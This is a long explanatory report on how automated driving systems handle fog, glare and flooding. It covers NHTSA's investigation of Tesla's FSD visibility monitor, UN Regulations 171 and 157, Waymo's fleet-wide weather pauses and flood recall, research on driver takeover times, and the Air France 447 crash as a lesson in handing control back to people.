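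When Tesla began dropping radar from its cars in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system", a runtime monitor meant to detect when the cameras' view has become too poor and warn the driver. Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to this monitor the next day.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Insurance Journal says typically precedes a potential recall. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), counts nine crashes, including the fatal one, and extends the investigation to about 3.2 million vehicles. It also lists six more recent incidents for analysis. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the monitor did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before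 impact. Tesla's answers revealed more such crashes, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla concluded from its analysis that the updated monitor might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March, NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and it is also concerned about the updated version. According to NHTSA, Tesla described a different remedy in an April 2025 earnings call, saying that a technique called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras.

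Nine crashes among millions of cars do not show how dangerous FSD is in fog. The count probably omits some crashes, since Tesla described gaps in its data that NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. The mileage needed to calculate a crash rate is also missing. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode but not by weather, so even a complete answer would not yield a rate for poor visibility. The crash reports are better evidence about the monitor, because they show that it could fail to warn the driver in ordinary glare and dust.

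In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla how long its system takes to recognise an obscured view after it first appears, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much later it disengages (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 metres during each second of delay. NHTSA also asked which conditions the system cannot recognise at all, and how many examples of fog, glare and dust its training data contained.

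NHTSA also asks what Tesla changed to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether the changes caused the system to miss more. It wants to know why Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. Tesla may have done this because drivers had grown tired of false alarms, but NHTSA does not give Tesla's reason. A quieter alert does not help with the agency's other concern, that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system.

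Tesla's public statements may have added to that confusion. NHTSA quotes a post in which the company claims that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and asks whether this is accurate. SAE does not expect even a Level 5 system to drive in those conditions.

Tesla's answers to NHTSA were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on driver alerts and false alarms. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after another Tesla crash on 13 October 2026, still described the case as an engineering analysis.

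### What UN Regulation 171 asks of driver assistance

Before a system can be approved under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), its manufacturer has to answer many of the questions that NHTSA put to Tesla after the crashes. UNECE is the UN commission through which governments agree on vehicle rules. The regulation took effect in September 2024 and covers Level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems. The manufacturer has to describe the system's boundaries, taking into account conditions such as fog, precipitation, light and road grip, and identify which of these the system can detect and how.

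When the system detects that it has passed a boundary, it must notify the driver immediately, withdraw its assistance in a way the driver can control, and go into stand-by. If it detects that the car is approaching a boundary, it must inform the driver with "appropriate lead time". It must also avoid switching rapidly between active and stand-by, as it might in patchy fog. One way to do this is to use two thresholds. For example, the system could stop assisting when visibility falls to 50 metres and resume only when it rises to 70.

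UNECE says that the system "shall aim to" detect the boundary of its operating conditions, and explains that this wording is for requirements that a system may not always be able to meet. A blocked sensor counts as a failure, and the system "shall be capable of" detecting failures that affect safety. A manufacturer therefore has a firmer duty to detect mud on the lens than to detect fog. This difference fits what is technically possible, but drivers need the warning just as much in fog.

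The regulation permits boundaries that the system cannot detect, but the manufacturer must document each one and convince the approval authority that the inability to detect it does not affect safe operation. For water depth, the manufacturer might argue that the driver can see the flood and stop. This argument is weaker if the driver has come to rely on the system, a risk the regulation acknowledges.

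RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, explains that under US self-certification the regulator checks vehicles only once they are in use. NHTSA therefore learned of the monitor's weaknesses from crash reports. It is uncertain whether prior approval would have exposed them, because the regulation leaves much to the manufacturer's description and the authority's judgement. But Tesla would at least have had to state which conditions its system could not recognise.

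FSD Supervised has since come to Europe, where RDW granted it provisional approval on 10 April 2026, according to the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026). RDW says it tested the system for more than a year and a half. It also says the European version is not comparable to the American one, so the US crashes cannot simply be counted against the European version.

*ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), a presentation by RDW staff, describes the newest "end-to-end" systems, in which one large learned model turns sensor data directly into steering and braking. These systems may not meet every requirement of Regulation 171, partly because it is sometimes impractical to bind them to specific limits. A conventional system may compute a visibility estimate that a monitor can compare with 50 metres. If an end-to-end model doesn't compute one, the monitor has to obtain it separately.

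EU law allows exemptions for new technology if the manufacturer proves that safety is at least equivalent. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, objected to the Dutch decision in *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), arguing that the system appears to do more than even the forthcoming amendments to Regulation 171 would allow. EU-wide approval requires a vote by the member states. In June, Traficom was still assessing the system's safety, particularly in Finnish conditions.

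## Suspending a whole fleet because of the forecast

A robotaxi company can use forecasts, official warnings and reports from the rest of its fleet to act before a car's own monitor detects a flooded street. It can keep every car in a city off the road before any of them reaches floodwater.

Robotaxi companies particularly need to be able to suspend a whole fleet because their cars share the same software and tend to make the same mistakes. If that software misjudges the water in an underpass, the company can lose one car after another until somebody intervenes. Pausing service across the whole city prevents this, but it also stops the many cars that would not have driven into floodwater.

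### Warnings, closed roads and smaller fleets

Waymo monitors forecasts, alerts and live weather conditions, according to a spokesperson in CBS News' *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities*. A forecast may come days ahead, but it covers a wide area and can change. The US National Weather Service issues a flash flood watch when flooding is possible and a flash flood warning when it is imminent or has begun. Live reports, such as those from a car that has encountered water, are the most certain but come last.

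According to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026), Waymo's cars can drive in heavy rain, but the company may pause them in intense rain or when flash flooding is possible. Waymo does not seem to have published a rainfall rate that separates "heavy" from "intense", so outsiders cannot check its decisions as they could check an airline's against a published minimum visibility.

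A company can also take smaller steps. Suppose it has 400 cars on the road, and each has a 2% chance of encountering a flooded street during a storm. The company should expect eight encounters. Sending half the cars home reduces that to four. Keeping cars off the roads that account for three quarters of the risk reduces it to two, with the whole fleet still in service, and doing both reduces it to one. Avoiding roads works better in this example, but only because the company knows which ones will flood, and debris in a storm drain can flood a street that the map marks as safe.

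A full pause takes time. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how, after a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the company told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves. If clearing the streets takes 40 minutes, a warning 20 minutes before a flood is too late for some cars, and those that have pulled over need to be on high ground.

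On 25 December 2025, Waymo paused service in the San Francisco Bay Area because of the "critical severity" of an official flash flood warning early that morning, it told KTVU (*Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*). A spokesperson confirmed to Guessing Headlights that the pause ended the same day (*Another Week, Another Pause*).

### Slowing down for the flood in San Antonio

In September 2025, floodwater from a storm in Phoenix trapped Waymo cars with passengers inside, and the company paused service there for three days, according to Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*. On 4 April 2026, an empty Waymo got stuck in high water in San Antonio, where the company had started carrying passengers in February. Traffic Technology Today reports that the car had to be pulled out.

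On 20 April, San Antonio's airport received 4.42 inches (112 mm) of rain, making it one of the airport's three wettest April days on record. Two flash flood warnings were in effect in the area that day, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*, but they may have come after the car described below reached the water.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says that an unoccupied car came to an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected that the water might be impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood carried it into Salado Creek, and Waymo needed most of the following Friday to retrieve it.

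The car adapted when it should have withdrawn. Slowing down helps in fog, but a car floats in deep water at any speed. For example, a 2.2-tonne car with an underside of 8 square metres displaces its own weight once the water rises about 28 centimetres above the underside. It then floats until water leaks in, and its tyres lose their grip, so a current can carry it away. If every speed leads to that result, even the best way of adapting has a far higher expected loss than stopping. Because nobody was on board, stopping would have meant a late pick-up or, at worst, a blocked lane.

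The car detected the water, and nothing in Waymo's account points to a broken sensor, so the failure lay in how the software responded. Waymo said that on higher-speed roads, its cars "may slow but not stop" when they detect a lane that may be impassable. It estimated that all 3,791 of the recalled driving systems had this defect.

Waymo first responded, on the same day, by restricting where and when the cars drove, using weather-related operational controls and changes to the cars' maps. It "modified the approved scope of operation", its term for something close to an operational design domain, to exclude more conditions with an elevated risk of meeting a flooded, higher-speed road. The recall covers the driving systems as they were before those changes, so Waymo treated a system with narrower operating limits as different equipment for the recall.

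Waymo does not describe any change to what a car does once it detects deep water, so a car that met a flood on a fast road the next day might still have slowed down and driven in. The new limits only made such an encounter less likely. Their great advantage was that Waymo could apply them to every car within hours. A month later, on 22 May, Claims Journal (2026) reported that Waymo was still working on additional software for flooded roads.

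Waymo's Safety Board decided on 24 April to issue a recall. NHTSA did not accept the narrower limits as a complete remedy. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), it marked the filing "Remedy Not Supplied" and required an amended report describing the remedy. Waymo does not appear to have published the amended report since. The two recalls it filed in November concern closed freeway lanes and hand signals at junctions, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

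### Atlanta floods before the warning

The interim remedy relied on somebody recognising the risk in time, and a month later in Atlanta nobody did. More than two inches of rain fell on the city during the afternoon rush hour on 20 May, and clogged storm drains made the flooding worse. An empty Waymo got stuck in the water. The company told FOX 5 Atlanta that this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any watch, warning or advisory, and before Waymo's other internal triggers could take effect (*Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*).

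The same storm submerged several ordinary cars and closed part of a motorway, so human drivers failed too. But one passenger's trip suggests that Waymo's software did worse than the drivers around it. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), Rachael Knudsen said that her 20-minute commute took two and a half hours and that her car got stuck three times.

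The Waymo first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety in a flooded church car park, and a member of staff reversed it out. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for five to ten minutes and then got out by itself. Finally it came to a bridge with water underneath. Cars in the left lane were getting through fairly easily, but the Waymo took the right lane, where the water was deeper. Staff reversed it out again, and Knudsen finished the trip in an Uber with a human driver.

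The first of these failures is troubling because the car was already withdrawing. A rule to stop in a safe place does not help if the car cannot distinguish a dry car park from a flooded one. The company also had a live report of flooding once its staff had to rescue the car, but the trip continued. A car park is not a "higher-speed roadway", so limits written for the recalled defect would not have applied there.

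Waymo said that only one car in Atlanta needed recovery and that the storm had "temporarily waylaid" a handful of others. It suspended service there. On 22 May it also paused service in all four of its Texas cities, this time because severe weather was forecast. AccuWeather also lists Nashville, bringing the total to six cities.

Waymo did not answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to a flood from a burst water main. No forecast or weather alert would warn of such a flood, and a fleet-wide pause can make up for the cars' poor judgement of water only when somebody knows the water is coming.

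### Two November storms in San Francisco

Waymo had more notice of the storm that reached San Francisco on 18 November 2026. The news site Infobae reported that the company monitored the storm for hours, reduced the number of cars on the road and stayed in touch with local emergency managers. Downtown San Francisco received 58.7 mm of rain that day, more than on any 18 November since 1918. The city's average for all of November is 66 mm.

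Cars in the smaller fleet still got stuck. Videos from before the pause showed one Waymo stopped in a flooded crossing and another idling in the middle of a road, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Waymo announced a full pause at about 11 am. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, said that at least five of its cars had stopped on flooded streets. One passenger, Amy Gutiérrez, waited half an hour at a flooded junction while other drivers honked, until staff remotely moved her car to the right-hand lane.

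Some of these cars may not have repeated the San Antonio mistake. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that one was disabled on a flooded stretch of Bayshore Boulevard. Another blocked a junction from the lane with the shallower water, as one would expect if it had stopped because of the flooding. Stopping may have protected that car, but it kept other drivers out of the lane.

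Five days later, Waymo stopped service ahead of bad weather. On Sunday 22 November it announced that Bay Area service would stop at 4 am on Monday, citing "severe atmospheric river forecasts, historic King Tides, and public safety advisories", according to WSB Radio's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). An atmospheric river is a long band of moist air that can bring very heavy rain, and king tides are the highest tides of the year. City officials had discussed the forecast with the company for several days.

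By Monday, forecasters expected less rain and wind than Lurie had first warned of, according to World Journal's *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務*, which relays a San Francisco Chronicle report. They predicted moderate rain on Tuesday and Wednesday, with gusts of 30 to 40 mph. The tide warning remained, and high tides can flood low streets near the shore even with almost no rain.

That part of the forecast was largely right. On Tuesday morning San Francisco recorded its highest November water level in more than 40 years, according to The Straits Times' *‘King tide’ waves batter California coast, soaking San Francisco* (2026). Water partly submerged cars in nearby Pacifica on Wednesday, and waves soaked parts of San Francisco, but the mass disruption that officials had feared for the holiday week did not happen.

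The decision to suspend a fleet can still be right if the storm turns out weaker than forecast. Suppose a pause loses 6,500 trips a day, and a flood that catches the fleet on the road does as much harm as losing 26,000 trips. The pause is worthwhile if the probability of such a flood is above 6,500/26,000, or 25%. The company should review its decision when the forecast changes. If the probability falls from 60% to 35%, the fleet should stay off the road, but if it falls to 15%, the company should end the pause early.

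It is less clear whether Waymo had to stop so early. Lurie advised residents to do their errands and holiday travel on Monday, but Waymo's riders had no service from 4 am that day. Pausing on Monday night instead would have let them use Waymo for those trips. But forecasters expected some tidal flooding from Monday onwards, and a company that has given its riders a day's notice may be reluctant to change its plan overnight.

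### What each trigger missed

The pauses began in three ways: on an official warning, after cars had got stuck, or on a forecast.

| Pause | Trigger | Cars caught by water before the pause | Time without passenger service |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 25 December 2025 | Flash flood warning | None reported | Less than a day |
| San Antonio, 20 April 2026 | Car swept away | One, and another two weeks earlier | About five weeks |
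| Atlanta, 20 May | Cars stuck | One recovered, "a handful" delayed | A week |
| Austin, Dallas and Houston, 22 May | Forecast | None reported | Less than a week |
| San Francisco, 18 November | Cars stuck, after Waymo had reduced the fleet | At least five | Less than a day |
| San Francisco, 23 November | Forecast | None reported | No restart date announced at the outset |

If an operator suspends the fleet only after a car gets stuck, there are no false alarms, since the flood is already there, but at least one car has to fail first. Suspending the fleet when a warning is issued avoids that if the warning comes early enough, which it did not in Atlanta. Suspending it because of a forecast leaves time to get the cars off the streets, but can mean canceling trips on days when the roads stay dry.

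The two longest pauses in the table followed failures, even though a forecast-based rule would be expected to interrupt service the most. San Antonio's pause lasted about five weeks, mainly because Waymo was reviewing its flood monitoring, not because of the weather. A failure can therefore leave riders without service for much longer than the storm itself would have.

Six pauses are too few to rank the triggers, especially since the storms differed. Newspapers also do not report the rainy days when Waymo kept driving and nothing happened, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often each trigger raises a false alarm.

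The number of lost trips also depends on the city. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). Divided evenly among about 11 cities, that would be roughly 6,500 trips per city per day. San Antonio, where Waymo had dozens of cars in April, would have lost far fewer than that per day, and the Bay Area would probably have lost more.

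The harm from each lost trip also varies. In the week of 23 November, the city was asking people to avoid unnecessary travel, so more riders than usual could stay at home. Waymo said the pause helped keep roads clear for emergency crews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*. The week without service after the Atlanta storm included days when people had to get to work, and some of them presumably drove.

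### When to start again

If a company used the same rain limit for stopping and restarting, its cars would return while the streets were still under water. Suppose it pauses them when rain exceeds 10 mm/h. Runoff from the surrounding streets adds a centimetre of water to an underpass for each millimetre of rain, and the drain removes up to 12 centimetres an hour. The rainfall rate changes on the hour.

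| Hour | Rain (mm/h) | Water in the underpass at the end of the hour | Restart at 10 mm/h or less | Restart after two hours at 2 mm/h or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 18 cm | Paused | Paused |
| 2 | 8 | 14 cm | Driving | Paused |
| 3 | 14 | 16 cm | Paused | Paused |
| 4 | 2 | 6 cm | Driving | Paused |
| 5 | 1 | 0 cm | Driving | Paused |
| 6 | 0 | 0 cm | Driving | Driving |

With a single limit, the cars return to service at the start of the second hour, when the water is deepest. They have to leave the streets again an hour later and return at the start of the fourth hour, when the underpass still holds 16 centimetres of water. If clearing the streets takes 40 minutes, much of the fleet will spend that time driving to and from its depots. The stricter rule keeps the cars in their depots until the underpass is dry.

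This suspends service for three more hours. It also uses rainfall as a substitute for water depth, which is what matters. The underpass may still be flooded after two nearly dry hours if the drain is blocked, or it may drain faster than expected and leave riders waiting longer than necessary. An inspection of the underpass, or a water gauge in it, could allow an earlier restart or prevent a premature one.

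Waymo set a similar condition for resuming service in November 2026. On 18 November, its app told San Francisco riders that service would return "when road conditions improve and the forecast looks clear", so better roads alone would not be enough. The rain eased, and the cars were back the next morning. For the pause of 23 November, Waymo promised to resume service gradually over the following days as the weather improved.

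Earlier restarts were less cautious about the forecast. On 25 December 2025 Waymo resumed service although a flash flood watch ran until 10 pm the next day. It may have treated the end of the warning as sufficient, which would mean it used the same limit for suspending and resuming service. In Atlanta it resumed on 27 May with more storms expected that weekend, according to CBS News' *Waymos back on Atlanta roads after severe weather led to suspended service*. Waiting for a completely clear forecast might keep a fleet parked for weeks in a rainy season, so some compromise is hard to avoid. But Waymo has not explained how it weighs the forecast against time out of service. In May it said only that it aims to resume "as soon as it's safe and reliable".

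Some cars may still drive during a "pause". On the night of 18 November, some drove to charging stations without passengers. In San Antonio, Waymo returned in stages. A week after the flood, it was testing cars with trained specialists on board. By 13 May, cars were driving themselves again without passengers, as Pope and Salazar (2026) reported in *Waymo issues software recall for all its vehicles*. Starting with empty cars protects passengers but not other road users, and the car that ended up in Salado Creek was also empty.

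By late May, passenger service had resumed in every paused city, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026). Amy Witherite, a personal injury lawyer, called the return premature and said that companies should first have to demonstrate safe performance in bad weather. She has a professional interest in the question, but she has a point about the evidence needed to restart. Dry streets are enough if the cars stopped only because of the weather, but if they also stopped because the software drove into water, operating in good weather doesn't show that the software will do better in the next storm.

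Waymo supplied more evidence after a different recall, over freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo updated the software to recognise these zones better and slow down in them, and began to return to freeways on 25 June. After the flooding recall, it brought the cars back while it was still developing the software, and relied on the weather limits to keep them away from water.

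## Handing control back to a person

A robotaxi company can bring its cars back to a depot when a storm approaches, but a Level 3 car relies on the person in the driver's seat to take over, and that person may have spent the past hour watching a film. UN Regulation 157 sets the rules for this handover on motorways and similar roads. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate without further input once the driver switches them on.

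UN Regulation No. 157 entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record (2020), which lists 57 parties. The original text (United Nations, 2021) covered only passenger cars at up to 60 km/h. The amended version (United Nations, 2023) also covers lorries and buses and raises the maximum to 130 km/h. A system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place.

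### From switching on to stopping

The driver has to activate the system deliberately, while belted in and available to take over. The car must have passed its self-checks and be on a road where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and opposing traffic is physically separated. The weather must also "allow the operation", but the regulation gives no figures for rain or visibility, so the manufacturer has to set them.

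If the weather worsens, the car must first slow down. If conditions no longer allow automated driving, it must ask the driver to take over. The United Nations calls this request a "transition demand" and distinguishes between planned and unplanned events. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop beforehand if the driver does nothing. Bad weather counts as an unplanned event, so the car must make the request "upon detection".

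At 130 km/h, the sequence for a driver who never responds looks like this:

| Time after the request begins | What happens | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A visual signal appears with a sound or vibration, and films and games on the car's screens stop | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | The request becomes more insistent and includes a vibration | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | The car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre" and switches on its hazard lights | 361 m |
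| About 19 s | The car stops, if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared | 524 m |

The regulation requires the escalation "latest after 4 s" and allows the stopping manoeuvre at "earliest 10 s". The ten seconds are therefore a minimum, with no stated maximum. After a severe failure, however, the car may start to stop at once.

For a planned event, the car in the table would have to make its request at least 524 metres in advance. With fog, the car might already be in it when it makes the request, and it has to keep driving for the next ten seconds. It can slow down during that time, but it must not stop unless the situation requires it. If visibility is falling by 10 metres a second, as in the earlier fog bank example, it will drop by 100 metres in those ten seconds. A system that can drive safely in visibility down to 50 metres would therefore need to make its request when visibility is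 still 150 metres, or slow down enough to compensate.

The car must also check that the driver can respond. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking and a conscious head movement, in the past 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it gives a warning and makes the formal request at most 15 seconds later. A driver who loses consciousness just after blinking could therefore travel for 55 seconds, or about 2 kilometres at 130 km/h, before the car begins its stopping manoeuvre.

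To take over, the driver can hold the wheel and steer, brake or accelerate. Holding the wheel is also enough if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by detecting that they are looking at the road. This check can show where the driver is looking, but not whether they understand why the car issued the takeover request.

If the car stops, the system switches off and the car may not move again without manual input. The driver cannot reactivate the system until they restart the engine, even if the fog has lifted.

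### How quickly and how well drivers take over

Ten seconds looks generous compared with most measured takeover times. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Averages in individual experiments ranged from less than a second to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or looking away from the road. They were faster if the situation was urgent or they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. A driver in real fog may not have practised a takeover for months.

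People take over faster when the situation is urgent, so short takeover times partly reflect the short deadlines that experimenters set. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when there was no imminent danger. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. If a car allowed only the minimum ten seconds before it began to stop, the slowest driver would not have been ready in time.

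Drivers also need time to regain full control after taking the wheel. In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds' notice of an obstacle. Those with five seconds decided sooner but generally handled the manoeuvre worse. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again, and a car at 130 km/h covers about 1.4 kilometres in 40 seconds.

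There is less evidence on weather. Li, Blythe and colleagues (2018) tested 76 younger and older drivers in a simulator and found that they took back control less well in adverse weather than in clear weather. This is expected, since drivers in fog can see less and have less time to look. At 60 km/h with 50 metres of visibility, a driver can see only three seconds ahead.

Most of these results come from simulators, where nobody can get hurt and volunteers expect something to happen. Real takeovers could well be slower. The results also affect the withdrawal rule, because the risk of standing down depends on who takes over. The 34% increase in fatal crash risk during rain or snow applies mostly to people who had been driving all along. The increase is probably larger for somebody who took the wheel ten seconds ago.

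### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The fullest account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency.

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet, at night, through a belt of tropical storms. The captain had just left the cockpit to rest, leaving two copilots, and the less experienced one was flying. An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, small tubes that face into the airflow and sense its pressure. Ice crystals probably blocked these probes, and the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60.

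The autopilot needs reliable airspeed readings, so it disconnected, as designed. The flight controls also changed from "normal law" to "alternate law". In normal law, the computers prevent the pilots from raising the nose so far that the aircraft stalls, which happens when air meets the wings at too steep an angle for them to produce enough lift. The version of alternate law that took effect did not include this protection.

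| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The flying copilot takes the controls and soon pulls the nose up |
| 11 s | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 s | The speed on the left-hand display becomes correct again |
| 46 s | A continuous stall warning begins, and the flying copilot applies full thrust and raises the nose further |
| About 1 min | All three displayed speeds are valid and agree |
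| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea |

A pilot has to lower the nose to recover from a stall. The copilots never identified the stall, and neither mentioned the warning, which sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

### What the disconnection caused and what it did not

The disconnection left two surprised pilots to fly by hand, in turbulence and at an altitude where the margin between normal flight and a stall is small. The aircraft rolled 8.4 degrees to the right in two seconds before anyone touched the controls. Engine thrust froze at a setting too low to maintain level flight because the automatic thrust control had been reducing speed shortly before. These problems followed from the loss of the speed readings and the automation's response to it.

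BEA found that the aircraft's movements matched the pilots' inputs until it left its safe range of flight. The flying copilot's inputs raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds and made the aircraft climb at up to 7,000 feet a minute, which used up its speed. In alternate law, the aircraft would have stayed close to level without any nose-up or nose-down input, so the copilot could have done much less for a short time. Doing nothing for long would have been dangerous, because with too little thrust the aircraft would have slowed down and eventually stalled.

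Earlier incidents support separating these causes, because the disconnection made the accident possible but usually ended harmlessly. Other crews had also lost their speed readings in cruise and had not applied the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable speeds, but none of the known cases had led to a significant departure from the flight path.

The displays made it harder for the crew to work out what had happened. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but the pilots received no message saying so. Instead, they received a series of messages about the consequences, including one that gave a maximum speed but no minimum. Guidance bars on the main display vanished and reappeared, at times indicating that the nose should go up. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning.

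The stall warning had a serious flaw. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings that triggered the warning as invalid, and it went silent. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, which silenced it.

Neither copilot had trained to fly by hand or handle unreliable airspeed readings at high altitude. They had practised stalls at low altitude, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming. BEA also criticises how the crew worked together. The captain had not clearly told both copilots who was in charge, and the flying copilot never said what he was trying to do.

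Neither the machine nor the pilots were solely to blame. The pilots' inputs were wrong, but BEA thought that other crews could well have ignored the first brief stall warning too, and it described the surprise as normal for any crew. More broadly, BEA criticized the safety model for assuming that pilots would first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the problem. Pilots who are too surprised to steady the aircraft are unlikely to diagnose what went wrong.

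### New probes, new training and a conviction

Air France had replaced the aircraft's type of probe across its A330 and A340 fleet by 11 June 2009. The European regulator EASA later banned that type on both models. In the summer of 2009, the airline added a simulator session on unreliable speeds, high-altitude flight in alternate law and the approach to a stall. In 2010, it changed its rules for relieving the captain, who now has to designate the relief copilot.

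In December 2010, EASA also told crews not to reconnect the autopilot after such an event until the speeds had been consistent for 30 seconds, because the aircraft might otherwise pitch suddenly.

BEA also asked EASA to consider a dedicated warning for unreliable speeds, to review the guidance bars and the silent stall warning, and to add surprise to simulator training. EASA's test pilots repeated the failure in a simulator and confirmed its existing severity rating of "major". BEA believed the accident had undermined that rating's assumptions about how pilots behave. The test pilots knew that the probes were about to fail, so their results are poor evidence of how a crew would respond to an unexpected failure.

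Prosecutors accused Air France of failing to train its crews for iced probes and Airbus of failing to warn airlines urgently enough, according to Associated Press' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026). A court acquitted both companies in April 2023. It found some "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

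On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal reversed that decision and convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. It held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of €225,000, according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked the causal chain in which the pilots acted. Both companies said they would appeal, Airbus to France's highest court.

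The court's finding is compatible with BEA's list of causes. BEA explains why the aircraft crashed without assigning blame, while the court had to decide who was legally responsible for putting the pilots in a situation they were not prepared for.

### The hardest moments and the least practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this kind of situation 26 years before the crash in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants but includes some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they don't know how to automate. These tend to be the difficult ones, and the operator gets less practice for them because the machine does the easy work.

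She gives several reasons why taking over is hard. Physical skills fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator may overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth. The operator then can't easily tell whether a fault or the corrections are causing the swings. The flying copilot on Air France 447 moved his control almost from stop to stop while trying to level the wings. This fits her description, although the BEA attributes his movements to surprise and unfamiliar controls.

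Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that workers in manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A Level 3 driver may get ten seconds to do the same. Continuous monitoring is not a realistic alternative, because after about half an hour people cannot keep their visual attention on something that hardly changes.

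Her most worrying point is that the operators of her day had learned their skills before automation, but their successors would not have that experience to draw on. The Air France copilots had never been trained to fly by hand at high altitude. Almost thirty years after her paper, *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) examined case studies from three fields to identify where the ironies persisted.

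The argument applies less fully to cars, at least for now. People who use automation only on motorways still drive in town, so they keep some of their skills. But they lose practice in the conditions that make the system hand back control, such as fog at motorway speed.

Automation can make travel safer overall even if handovers are dangerous. Suppose that drivers meet 1,000 difficult situations and crash in one. An automated system handles 950 of these without a crash and hands over the other 50. If the unprepared drivers crash in one handover out of 100, each handover is ten times as dangerous as a difficult situation in manual driving. The expected number of crashes still falls from 1 to 0.5. If the system handed over 150 situations, the expected number would be 1.5, and the drivers would be safer without it. A Level 3 system therefore has to hand over rarely, but this gives its drivers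 less practice.

### Earlier warnings, practice and partial automation

The most direct response is to give people more time. If a forecast or another car reports a fog bank 5 kilometres ahead, a driver at 130 km/h can have more than two minutes' notice, compared with the 40 seconds needed to steer steadily. The regulation could require this earlier warning by treating reported fog as a planned event. This would cause more false alarms, since the fog may lift or turn out to be thin.

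Early notice helps only if it changes what people do. The Air France crew knew about the storms more than an hour and a half before they lost the speed readings. BEA points out that the captain could have delayed his rest by about 15 minutes and stayed in the cockpit until the aircraft had crossed the storm belt. It doesn't claim this would have prevented the crash.

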